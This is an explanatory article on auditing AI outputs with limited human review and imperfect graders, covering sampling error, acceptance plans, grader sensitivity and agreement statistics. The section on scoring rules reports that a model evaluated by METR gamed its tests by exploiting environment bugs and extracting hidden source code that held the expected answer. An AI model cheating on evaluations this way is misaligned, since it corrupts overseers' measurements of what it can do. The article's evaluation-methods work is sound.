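# Auditing a sample of AI outputs with a limited review budget and unreliable graders

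## What a sample audit of AI outputs has to establish

A sample audit judges a large body of work by checking a small part of it. Manufacturers have inspected goods this way since the 1920s, usually because checking every item cost too much and sometimes because the check destroyed the item. Developers of AI models now have a similar problem because models produce text and code faster than people can read it, and expert review is slow and expensive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) found very little guidance on how much human review to keep once a model takes over most of the grading.

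The graders also make mistakes. So an audit has to use a small number of fallible verdicts to support a claim about everything the model produced, and the developer has to decide beforehand what kind of claim to make.

### A worked example and its terms

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a month and its developer can pay for 1,000 human reviews. An output is one unit of model work that a person can judge by itself, such as an answer, a summary or a code change. A defect is an output that fails the written standard of the audit. Suppose also that 2% of the outputs are defective, which makes 2,000 a month. The developer doesn't know this figure and wants to. (All these numbers are invented, and whatever follows from them is arithmetic.)

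The developer starts by drawing a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection. Nobody could say how user complaints or a reviewer's own picks relate to the rest of the month's outputs, though they would be easier to collect. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes every use of a sample to characterise a lot as an extrapolation from measured to unmeasured product, and random selection makes that extrapolation defensible.

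The defect rate still varies by chance from one random sample to another. If reviewers who made no mistakes found 20 defects in 1,000 outputs, the estimated defect rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The interval accounts only for sampling variation, so it does not widen to reflect reviewers' mistakes, even if they misjudge half the outputs.

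A grader marks outputs as sound or defective, and can be a person (a reviewer) or a model (an automated grader). Testing either kind requires reference labels, the verdicts that the tester treats as true, which usually come from experts who settle disputed cases by discussion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes human judgement as the truth and assumes that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. Kim also treats human ratings as the gold standard. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model imitates people, but when the reviewers' own mistakes are part of the problem, the reference labels have to come from a more careful process than ordinary review.

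Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly defective outputs that the grader marks defective, and specificity is the share of truly sound outputs that the grader marks sound. In the example the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. (Lee and colleagues define the two the other way round, with sensitivity referring to correct outputs, so their figures need swapping before anyone compares them with these.)

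### Four uses of an audit

The most obvious use of an audit is to estimate the defect rate. This requires a random sample, enough reviews for the precision the developer wants, and some knowledge of the grader's error rates, but it doesn't require repairing any defects.

A second use is to accept or reject a batch. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, says the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch, or lot, is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the quality of the lot". The developer needs a threshold that separates good batches from bad ones and a tolerable level for each of two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. Training material from CQE Academy (2019) gives 5% and 10%, respectively, as the most common targets.

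Suppose the developer considers a 2% defect rate tolerable and a 4% rate unacceptable, and passes the month if the sample contains no more than 30 defects. With perfect reviewers, this rule would reject a month with a 2% rate about one time in 100 and accept one with a 4% rate about six times in 100. Both risks are within the usual targets, although the same sample gives only a rough estimate of the actual rate.

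The developer may instead want to find defects and fix them. A random sample has no special merit for that purpose. Success depends on how many of the defects reviewers see and how many of those they recognise. The old industrial literature kept this job separate from the previous one. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, from the telephone manufacturer's quality handbook, distinguishes inspectors' work of accepting or rejecting product from the "operational sorting" that a shop might do on its own product.

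Finally, an audit can give producers a reason to take care, whether the producer is a contractor, an internal team or, during training, the model itself. This works only if the producer cannot tell which outputs people will check and a bad result has consequences. In the example, a defect has a 1% chance of being reviewed and then an 80% chance of being detected, so only one defect in 125 has consequences. Whether such a small chance changes the producer's behaviour depends on how large the consequences are and how the producer adapts.

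### Why fixing what the audit finds does so little

Let *p* be the defect rate and *f* the audit fraction, the share of all outputs that people review. A defect survives in one of two ways. Either nobody reviews it, which has probability 1 − *f*, or a reviewer looks at it and passes it, which has probability *f* × (1 − sensitivity). These add up to 1 − *f* × sensitivity. So if reviewers fix every defect they find, the rate that remains is

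*p* × (1 − *f* × sensitivity).

In the example, a 1% audit lowers the defect rate from 2% to 2% × (1 − 0.01 × 0.8), or 1.984%. After a month of work, the reviewers have removed 16 defects and left 1,984. The formula slightly overstates the benefit, because it assumes that every repair succeeds and that reviewers never damage sound outputs by "fixing" them.

| Audit fraction | Reviews a month | Defect rate after repairs |
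| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.984% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.84% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.4% |

The developer would have to review 62,500 outputs a month to halve the defect rate. Even reviewing every output would leave a defect rate of 0.4%, because the grader misses a fifth of the defects in the outputs it reviews.

Removing defects is the weakest use of a sample audit because its effect depends on the fraction of outputs reviewed, while the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number reviewed. If the model's volume grows tenfold and the budget stays at 1,000, the estimate is about as precise as before, but removal now lowers the defect rate only from 2% to 1.9984%. The standards body ASTM says in its sampling standard B762 that anyone who relies on sampling must be willing to accept lots that contain some nonconforming articles. Reviewing outputs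 where defects are likely to cluster finds more of them, sometimes many more, but those outputs are not a simple random sample, so the raw share of defects among them no longer estimates the overall rate.

The 16 defects can be far more useful as evidence of an underlying fault than as a list of outputs to fix. If they lead the developer to a faulty prompt or a bad training set, correcting it also improves outputs that no one reviewed.

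### What to settle before drawing the sample

An audit first needs a written standard for what counts as a defect, because a defect rate is meaningless without one. A standard such as "the summary is accurate" leaves each reviewer to decide whether an omission counts. A usable standard covers common borderline cases, preferably with examples, and outputs that reach the right result by a forbidden method.

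The error rate an audit reports depends on the unit it counts. Suppose each of a model's answers contains ten factual claims, and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. Then about 18% of the answers contain at least one error, so an auditor could correctly report an error rate of 2% or 18% for the same text, depending on whether they count claims or answers.

The audit also has to define the population, the set of outputs that the result is supposed to describe. This might be everything the model generated, only what users saw, or only what the logging system kept. ASTM E2762 defines an inspection lot as units from conditions "that are considered uniform", and a calendar month of outputs may not qualify. If the developer replaces the model halfway through the month and the defect rate goes from 1% to 3%, the average of 2% is accurate for the month but isn't the defect rate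 of either model.

Auditors also have to choose how to classify defects by severity. The same ASTM standard separates major defects, which are likely to cause failure or materially reduce the item's usefulness, from minor ones, which have little bearing on its use, and it allows for a critical class above both. A single defect rate that pools misplaced commas with invented drug dosages is hard to act on. But when defects are counted by class, the rate for a rare class is hard to estimate. If one output in a thousand has a critical defect, a sample of 1,000 will contain one such output on average, and about 37% of samples that size will contain none.

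The developer should also write down, before the audit, what each result will trigger. The release goes ahead if the result is below one figure and stops if it is above another, and for results in between the reviewers perhaps take a second sample. Setting these thresholds in advance helps keep the developer from changing them after seeing the result. It also shows when an audit isn't worth running, because if every plausible result leads to the same action, the reviewers could spend their month on something else.

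### When the scoring rule decides the result

Of these choices, the standard can matter more than all the statistics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined this horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A longer horizon means a more capable model.

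The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and METR detected more of it than with any public model it had evaluated in the same test setup. Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallowed, to get a better score. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026), in its summary of the evaluation, scored the attempts in three ways:

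- Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With the cheating attempts discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With the cheating attempts counted as successes, it was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

All three figures come from the same data, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Both other estimates fall outside the first interval. An interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is fixed.

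Discarding the doubtful attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so it changed the population as well as the scoring. METR had a standard rule but still declined to call any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A written rule also applies only to the cheating that somebody notices, and METR acknowledges that its result depends heavily on detection.

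A time horizon is different from a defect rate, but both depend on whether a given piece of work passes, which a reviewer has to decide for every output. Other evaluations show how much the answer can depend on the standard used. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's "employee standard", including the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index.

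Standards are harder to write for more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a METR exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. "Useful to an expert" may well be the right standard for such work, but a second team of auditors would struggle to apply it the same way without examples of what the experts had in mind.

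### What grader error does to the count

Even with a good standard, the grader in the example gives a badly misleading count. In a sample of 1,000 outputs with 20 defects, it catches 80% of the 20 and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 sound outputs. On average the verdicts fall out like this:

| | Truly defective | Truly sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked defective | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Marked sound | 4 | 951 | 955 |
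| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true defect rate is 2%, but the apparent rate, the share of outputs that the grader marks defective, is about 4.5%. Only about 35% of the flags are correct, even though the grader's specificity is 97%. Sound outputs outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, so a 3% error rate among them produces more flags than there are defects to find.

The error can also run the other way. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates accuracy when true accuracy is low and understates it when true accuracy is high. In terms of defects, the example grader reports too many when the true rate is below about 13% and too few when it is above that. The grader also understates changes in the defect rate. If the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the apparent rate would rise only from 4.5% to 6.1%.

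The grader's errors undermine all four uses of the audit. The estimated defect rate is more than twice the true rate. Nearly two thirds of flagged outputs have nothing wrong with them, so that share of repair effort is wasted and that share of penalties on producers is undeserved. The acceptance rule is affected most. The limit of 30 defects in 1,000, which passed a month with a 2% defect rate about 99 times in 100 when reviewers were perfect, now rejects such a month about as often. Even a month with no defects would fail nearly half the time. The developer has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity before correcting the limit, because the right limit depends on both and can't be guessed.

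## How many outputs to review when reviewers make no mistakes

Suppose for now that every reviewer judges every output correctly. No real audit works like that, but the assumption shows the most that a random sample of a given size can establish, because grader error can only add uncertainty.

### The margin of error

Each defective output scores 1 and each sound one scores 0. If a share *p* of all outputs is defective, the score of one random output has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The observed defect rate is the average of *n* independent scores, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and its standard error is the square root of that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for pass-or-fail tests of language models. In large samples, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

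In the example the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. So 1,000 reviews that find 20 defects give an estimate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

A margin of half a point takes about 3,000 reviews and a quarter of a point about 12,000, because halving the margin requires four times as many reviews. The developer has to guess *p* beforehand. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) points out that a guess below the true rate leaves the sample too small. If the true rate were 4%, 1,000 reviews would give a margin of 1.2 points.

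The draws aren't quite independent, since reviewers never read the same output twice. With *N* outputs in total, this multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), the finite-population correction. It makes very little difference unless reviewers read a large share of the outputs:

| Outputs in the month | Reviews | Audit fraction | Margin at a 2% defect rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
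| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.61 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.863 points |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.868 points |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 0.086 points |

Auditing a month of 10 million outputs takes hardly more reviews than auditing a month of 100,000 to the same precision. Reviewing 1% of each would take 99,000 more reviews for the larger month, and the developer may not need the added precision. Klie and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that the finite population correction, which adjusts for batch size, can be ignored when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch.

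The correction applies only to claims about the outputs that already exist. If reviewers read all 100,000, the developer would know the month's defect rate exactly but would still know the model's underlying defect rate only to within about 0.09 points. Miller's formulas apply to claims about the underlying rate, since he treats test questions as draws from an unlimited supply. A developer who wants to predict next month's quality should do the same and leave the correction out.

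### Intervals for low defect rates

The normal interval takes its standard error from the observed rate, so a sample without defects gives an interval of zero width at 0%. This is a serious flaw when defects are rare. At a true rate of 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 outputs contain no defects, and their intervals all exclude the true rate. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

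Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and true success rates anywhere between 0 and 1. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short. Two methods held up even in the small samples:

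- The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error taken from *p* itself. The earlier range of 1.3% to 3.1% for 20 defects in 1,000 is a Wilson interval.
- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After *k* defects in *n* reviews, it runs between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution.

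A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees coverage of at least 95% and usually exceeds that. Bowyer and colleagues consider it needlessly wide, but Klie and colleagues recommend it because they would rather review slightly too many items than too few. The Wilson interval seems better for tracking a defect rate from month to month, but the extra caution of Clopper–Pearson makes sense when the developer is promising that a rate is below some limit.

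Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For an audit, the expected number of defects in the sample is a better guide to whether the interval is reliable than the number of reviews. If 2% of outputs are defective, a sample of 1,000 contains 20 defects on average, and the normal interval works well. If only one in a thousand is defective, a sample of that size often contains none, and the interval then has zero width.

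### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read *n* outputs and find no defects. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. (It is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/*n*.)

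A thousand clean reviews therefore show that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows for up to 300 defects in the month. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews, and below 0.01% about 30,000. If the sample contains one defect, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 reviews.

A model that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 reviews will find no failures. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The developer needs either a model with a failure rate far below the limit or a sample well above the minimum.

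This makes random sampling a poor way to rule out rare, severe failures. If one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous drug dosage, the month's outputs include ten such failures, and 1,000 random reviews have about a 10% chance of including any of them. The developer could pool clean samples from several months if the model and its use stayed the same, but at 1,000 reviews a month it would take two and a half years to show that the rate is below 0.01%. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, so a targeted search is a better way to find such failures.

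### Acceptance plans

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to accept or reject a batch with few inspections. They set out the method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and published ready-made plans in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), which dates the first of the underlying ideas to 1924. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the practice spread during the Second World War because the military needed assurance about the quality of its supplies.

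In the simplest plan, reviewers check *n* outputs and reject the batch if they find more than *c* defects. According to NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, two common ways to choose *n* and *c* are to look them up in tables and to solve for them from two requirements. The requirements use two defect rates chosen by the developer, an acceptable quality level and a rejectable quality level. Steland's (2014) *Sampling Plans for Control-Inspection Schemes Under Independent and Dependent Sampling Designs* states the requirements formally. The plan must accept the batch with probability at least 1 − α when the defect rate is at or below the acceptable level, and with probability at most β when it is at or above the rejectable level, where α is the producer's risk and β is the consumer's risk.

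Take 1% as acceptable and 5% as rejectable, with the usual risks of 5% and 10%. Klie and colleagues describe a search that starts by allowing no defects and raises *c* until one sample size satisfies both requirements:

| Defects allowed (*c*) | Most reviews that keep the producer's risk within 5% | Fewest reviews that keep the consumer's risk within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
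| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

The first row where the two ranges meet is *c* = 3, and the smallest sample that works is 132. Plotting the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Some points on it are:

| True defect rate | Chance that the plan *n* = 132, *c* = 3 accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% |
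| 3% | 43.8% |
| 4% | 22.2% |
| 5% | 9.9% |

This curve slopes, whereas an ideal one would drop straight from 100% to zero at the boundary between good and bad. The month in the running example, at 2%, would pass nearly three times in four. A developer who finds that too lenient or too strict has to move the two levels closer together, which takes more reviews. Separating 2% from 4% at the same risks takes roughly 600 reviews. Separating 1.5% from 2% with both risks at 5% takes about 7,360, according to *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (Ursini, Poletti and colleagues, 2025).

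Allowing no defects in the sample requires the smallest sample, but it rejects a lot of good work. Dodge and Romig give an example with batches of 1,000 pieces and a consumer's risk of 10%, meaning a 10% chance of accepting a batch with a 3% defect rate. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets that limit, as does a sample of 170 with up to two allowed. When the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%, using the smaller sample rejects 29% of its batches, compared with only 4% for the larger one.

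The chance that a passed batch is bad differs from the consumer's risk because it also depends on how common bad batches are. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) calculates this chance for batches that only just pass plans from ISO 2859-1, an international standard. With the small samples that the standard recommends for lenient quality levels, the chance that such a batch is worse than the acceptable level is close to 1. Similarly, if all defect rates were equally likely beforehand, a batch that passed the plan above with exactly three defects in 132 would have about a 95% chance of having a defect rate above 1%. Passing the plan is therefore good evidence that the defect rate is not very high, but poor evidence that it meets the acceptable level.

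All these probabilities assume, as Dodge and Romig's theory did, that inspection "never overlooks a defect".

### Stopping early

A single plan always uses its full sample, even if the first 20 outputs are all defective. A double plan starts with a smaller sample and adds a second only if the first result is borderline. One double plan that meets the same two requirements starts with 88 outputs. The batch passes if they contain at most one defect and fails if they contain more than four. If they contain two, three or four, reviewers check another 88, and the batch passes if the combined total is at most four.

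A sequential plan allows a decision after every review. The usual version compares how likely the results so far would be at a 5% defect rate with how likely they would be at 1%. With the same risks as before, the batch passes after 55 clean reviews, and each defect found adds 40 to that number. The batch fails if the second defect is found within the first 9 reviews, the third within the first 49, and so on.

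| Plan | Average reviews for a 1% batch | Most reviews possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 132 | 132 |
| Double | 107 | 176 |
| Sequential | about 80 | no limit unless the developer sets one |

Dodge and Romig found that double sampling generally saved more than 10% of inspections and sometimes as much as 50%. They also warned that the interruption and extra handling often made single sampling the better choice, and noticed that people tended to like double plans because they offered a second chance. Extra handling matters less for text than for telephone parts, but a sequential plan still requires verdicts to arrive in order, which is awkward when twenty reviewers work in parallel. Early stopping also leaves a small sample whose raw defect rate is a biased estimate. Klie and colleagues follow older textbook advice and always complete the first sample of a double plan to get at least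 a rough idea of the defect rate.

### A test on annotated data

In 2024, Klie and colleagues used acceptance sampling to work out how many labels in a machine learning dataset an expert must check, and believed they were the first to do so. They compared single, double and sequential plans against confidence intervals in two settings. In the strict setting, an error rate of 1% was acceptable and 3% was not, and the interval had a margin of one percentage point. In the relaxed setting, those rates were 2% and 5%, and the margin was two points. For batches of 1,000, the best sequential plan needed about half as many checks as a confidence interval.

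They then ran 1,000 simulated inspections on each of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with names marked in them, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. Under the strict setting, a sequential plan needed about 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single plan and at least 803 for an interval. In IMDB, a set of sentiment labels, the error rate was 2%, which is between the strict setting's two levels. The sequential plan needed 462 checks on average for this dataset, compared with 682 for the single plan and at least 992 for an interval.

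The saving of "up to 50%" is best taken as a rough guide, because it depends on which interval the plan is compared with. A plan that separates 1% from 3% doesn't have to be compared with an interval of exactly one point. Under the relaxed setting, an interval for IMDB could take as few as 260 checks, fewer than the single plan's 305. The published sizes also conflict, since the relaxed single plan has 425 checks for a batch of 1,000 but 305 for a dataset of nearly 25,000, although the larger dataset should need slightly more.

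The study also relied on calculation and simulation, and it recommended trials in live annotation projects. There is little sign that anyone has since used the method on model outputs. The arithmetic would work for them too, since the plans depend only on batch size and error counts, but the study assumes that errors occur independently.

### Outputs that fail together

Outputs are not independent when reviewers take them in groups. Reading ten answers from each of 100 users may be quicker than reading 1,000 scattered ones, but one user's answers tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. If each group has *m* outputs and the correlation between outputs in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the 1,000 reviews give about as much information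 as 357 independent ones, and the margin of error widens from 0.9 to 1.5 points.

The developer can measure the effect without knowing ρ. Miller's clustered standard error starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of outputs in the same group. The term is the product of the two outputs' distances from the average score, divided by *n*². Pairs that fail together add to the total, and pairs with opposite results reduce it. Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three existing benchmarks:

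- On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.
- On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.
- On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

DROP has 9,622 questions, but because the error was three times as large, they provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, handles them the same way.

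An audit needs this adjustment if the developer sampled whole users or conversations, or wants to draw conclusions about new users and prompts. A simple random sample of the month's outputs gives a valid estimate for that month without it, even if the defects cluster, because each output had the same chance of selection. If a single faulty template caused half the month's defects, the 2% estimate is still right for that month, but it is a poor forecast for the next one.

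With only a few groups, even the clustered error is too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage at every sample size. It is safest to spread the reviews over as many users and prompts as possible. Reviewing in groups can still be useful, because several outputs from one prompt can show that the prompt is at fault. Steland similarly recommends sampling neighbouring solar panels in the field because it reveals local clusters of damage.

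Grouping is especially harmful to acceptance plans. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025), which covers construction materials such as concrete, warns that ignoring correlation between successive samples can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic. Suppose the 132 outputs in the plan above come from 33 prompts, four from each, and the four are always either all good or all defective. One bad prompt then produces four defects, enough to reject the batch. The plan accepts a batch with 1% defects only 72% of the time instead of 96%, and a batch with 5% defects 18% of the time instead of 10%, so both the producer and the consumer are worse off.

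## Measuring how often reviewers are wrong

Reviewers miss some defects and flag some sound outputs. The running example uses assumed values of 80% for sensitivity and 97% for specificity, but a real developer has to measure both.

Specificity takes fairly little work to measure. If a reviewer flags 45 outputs in a sample of 1,000, and experts re-examine those 45 and confirm 16 as defective, the other 29 were false alarms. The sample contains about 20 defects and 980 sound outputs, so the specificity is roughly 97%. It would still be roughly 97% if the sample contained 40 defects.

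Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the reviewer missed only about four defects, and they are among the 955 outputs that the reviewer passed. If experts reread a random 200 of those outputs, they would find less than one missed defect on average. To be sure of finding them all, they would have to reread all 955, and expert time usually costs more than ordinary review.

In full expert adjudication, two experts judge each output without seeing the reviewer's verdict or each other's, then resolve their differences by discussion or with a third expert. This method assumes that experts are right when they agree. Most developers can afford it for only a few hundred outputs, which contain a handful of defects at a 2% defect rate, so they need other ways to estimate sensitivity.

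### Two reviewers on the same outputs

In a blind second review, reviewer B reads the same 1,000 outputs as reviewer A without seeing A's verdicts. Suppose experts then check everything that either of them flagged. They confirm that A found 16 defects and B found 15, and that 12 of these are the same:

| | B found it | B missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A found it | 12 | 4 |
| A missed it | 3 | unknown |

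The 15 defects that B found can serve as a test for A. A found 12 of them, so A's sensitivity is about 12/15, or 80%. If the 16 defects that A found are 80% of the total, the sample contains 20. By the same reasoning, B's sensitivity is 12/16, or 75%. Together they found 19 defects, so the estimate implies one more that neither found. In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number of defects that both found.

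Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software testers also use it widely, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017). The paper extends the method to items with several defects each, where nobody can tell which defects both inspectors found. It uses the covariance between the inspectors' counts in place of the number of defects found by both.

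The basic estimate assumes no false alarms, so experts had to check the flags. Without that check, A would have reported about 45 defects and B about 44, with about 13 in common, and the formula would have given roughly 150 defects instead of 20. The experts had to check about 76 outputs, far fewer than 1,000.

It also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, so that A is no more likely to miss a defect that B missed than one that B found. Suppose the sample also contains ten defects that neither reviewer can recognise, such as invented citations that look genuine. The true total is then 30, and A's sensitivity is 16/30, or 53%. But the counts of 16, 15 and 12 do not change, so the estimate is still 80%.

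Even without a complete blind spot, some defects are harder than others for everyone. B then finds mostly the easier ones, and A catches a larger share of those than of all defects. Two-reviewer estimates of sensitivity are therefore usually too high.

Asking one person to read everything twice is probably worse. A conference abstract, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one comparison, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance.

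Even if the assumptions hold, a month of double review gives only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 15 is 55% to 93%. Ten months at the same rate would narrow it to 73% to 86%, but would require 10,000 extra reviews.

### Estimating error without reference labels

Some statistical models estimate reviewers' error rates without expert checks. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each output as correct and uses those verdicts to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is defective, giving more weight to more reliable reviewers. The model keeps updating the rates and probabilities from each other until they stop changing.

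Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two reviewers, A and B, but they must read two groups of outputs with different defect rates. For a single group, the data are the shares of outputs that both reviewers flag, only A flags, only B flags and neither flags. These shares add up to one, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the defect rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. A second group adds three independent shares but only one unknown, its own defect rate, which makes six independent shares and six unknowns. The method works only if each reviewer's error rates are the same in both groups.

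The standard forms of both methods still assume independent errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Seven open-weight language models each judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, producing 52,500 verdicts. The paper then compares a standard model's estimates with error rates calculated from human labels.

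On the balanced data, where half the answers were correct, the repeated verdicts were so similar that ten of them carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the value from the human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation raised the coverage to 90% on the balanced data, but the corrected model generally needs five verdicts per item, whereas the standard one needs three.

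These were repeat verdicts from single models, and different people presumably make less similar mistakes. Still, as in the two-reviewer estimate, shared mistakes make graders look more accurate than they are.

The models also need more reviews than a small audit has. With three verdicts per output, 1,000 reviews cover only 333 outputs, which contain about seven defects, too few to estimate any reviewer's sensitivity precisely enough to be useful.

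### What agreement statistics measure

Many teams report how often their reviewers agree, because measuring agreement requires no reference labels. Two independent reviewers with the example's error rates agree on 93.7% of outputs. But nearly all outputs are sound, so reviewers would agree on most of them whatever their skill.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

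κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each reviewer in the example flags 4.54% of outputs. Two people who flagged that share at random would agree on 0.0454² + 0.9546², or 91.3%, of outputs. The reviewers agree on 93.66%, so kappa is (0.9366 − 0.9133) / (1 − 0.9133), or about 0.27, which is poor or fair on most published scales.

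The same two reviewers would get a kappa of 0.61 if half the outputs were defective. Their skill hasn't changed, and they would actually agree less often:

| Defect rate | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A low kappa in an audit of rare defects is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are bad, and kappas from datasets with very different defect rates are not comparable.

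Some analysts use Gwet's AC1 instead when one category is rare. Its formula has the same form, but it calculates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of outputs flagged. This chance-agreement figure is small when nearly all verdicts are the same, so AC1 stays high, and it can be too high. Two people who each flagged 4.54% of outputs at random would score 0.91, close to the competent reviewers' 0.93.

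*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha suits audits with more than two reviewers, missing verdicts or ordered grades, and uses it to test whether a model can replace a human annotator. But alpha doesn't solve the problem of rare defects, since it would also be about 0.27 for the two reviewers in a large sample.

It seems best to report the full table of verdicts next to any coefficient. In the example, when one reviewer flags an output, the other flags it only 30% of the time. A developer can understand that figure without knowing the formulas, and it shows that most flags need to be checked again. None of these statistics measures accuracy, though, because two reviewers who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

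### Seeded items

A seeded item is an output with a known reference label that the developer mixes into a reviewer's ordinary work without telling them. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 seeded defects, their sensitivity on those items is 80%, plus or minus about eight points. This estimate doesn't require a second reviewer or the assumption that reviewers miss defects independently. Seeding also takes less work than collecting natural defects. If 2% of ordinary outputs are defective, the developer would have to adjudicate about 5,000 of them to obtain 100 defects. Seeded sound outputs can measure specificity in the same way.

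Airport security has long tested screeners with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must attend further training.

Results from seeded defects apply to real ones only if both are about as hard to spot. A test built from defects that reviewers caught earlier is too easy, because it excludes everything they missed. Defects found through user complaints or failures in use are better seeds. Planting errors by hand gives more control but may produce mistakes that the model would never make.

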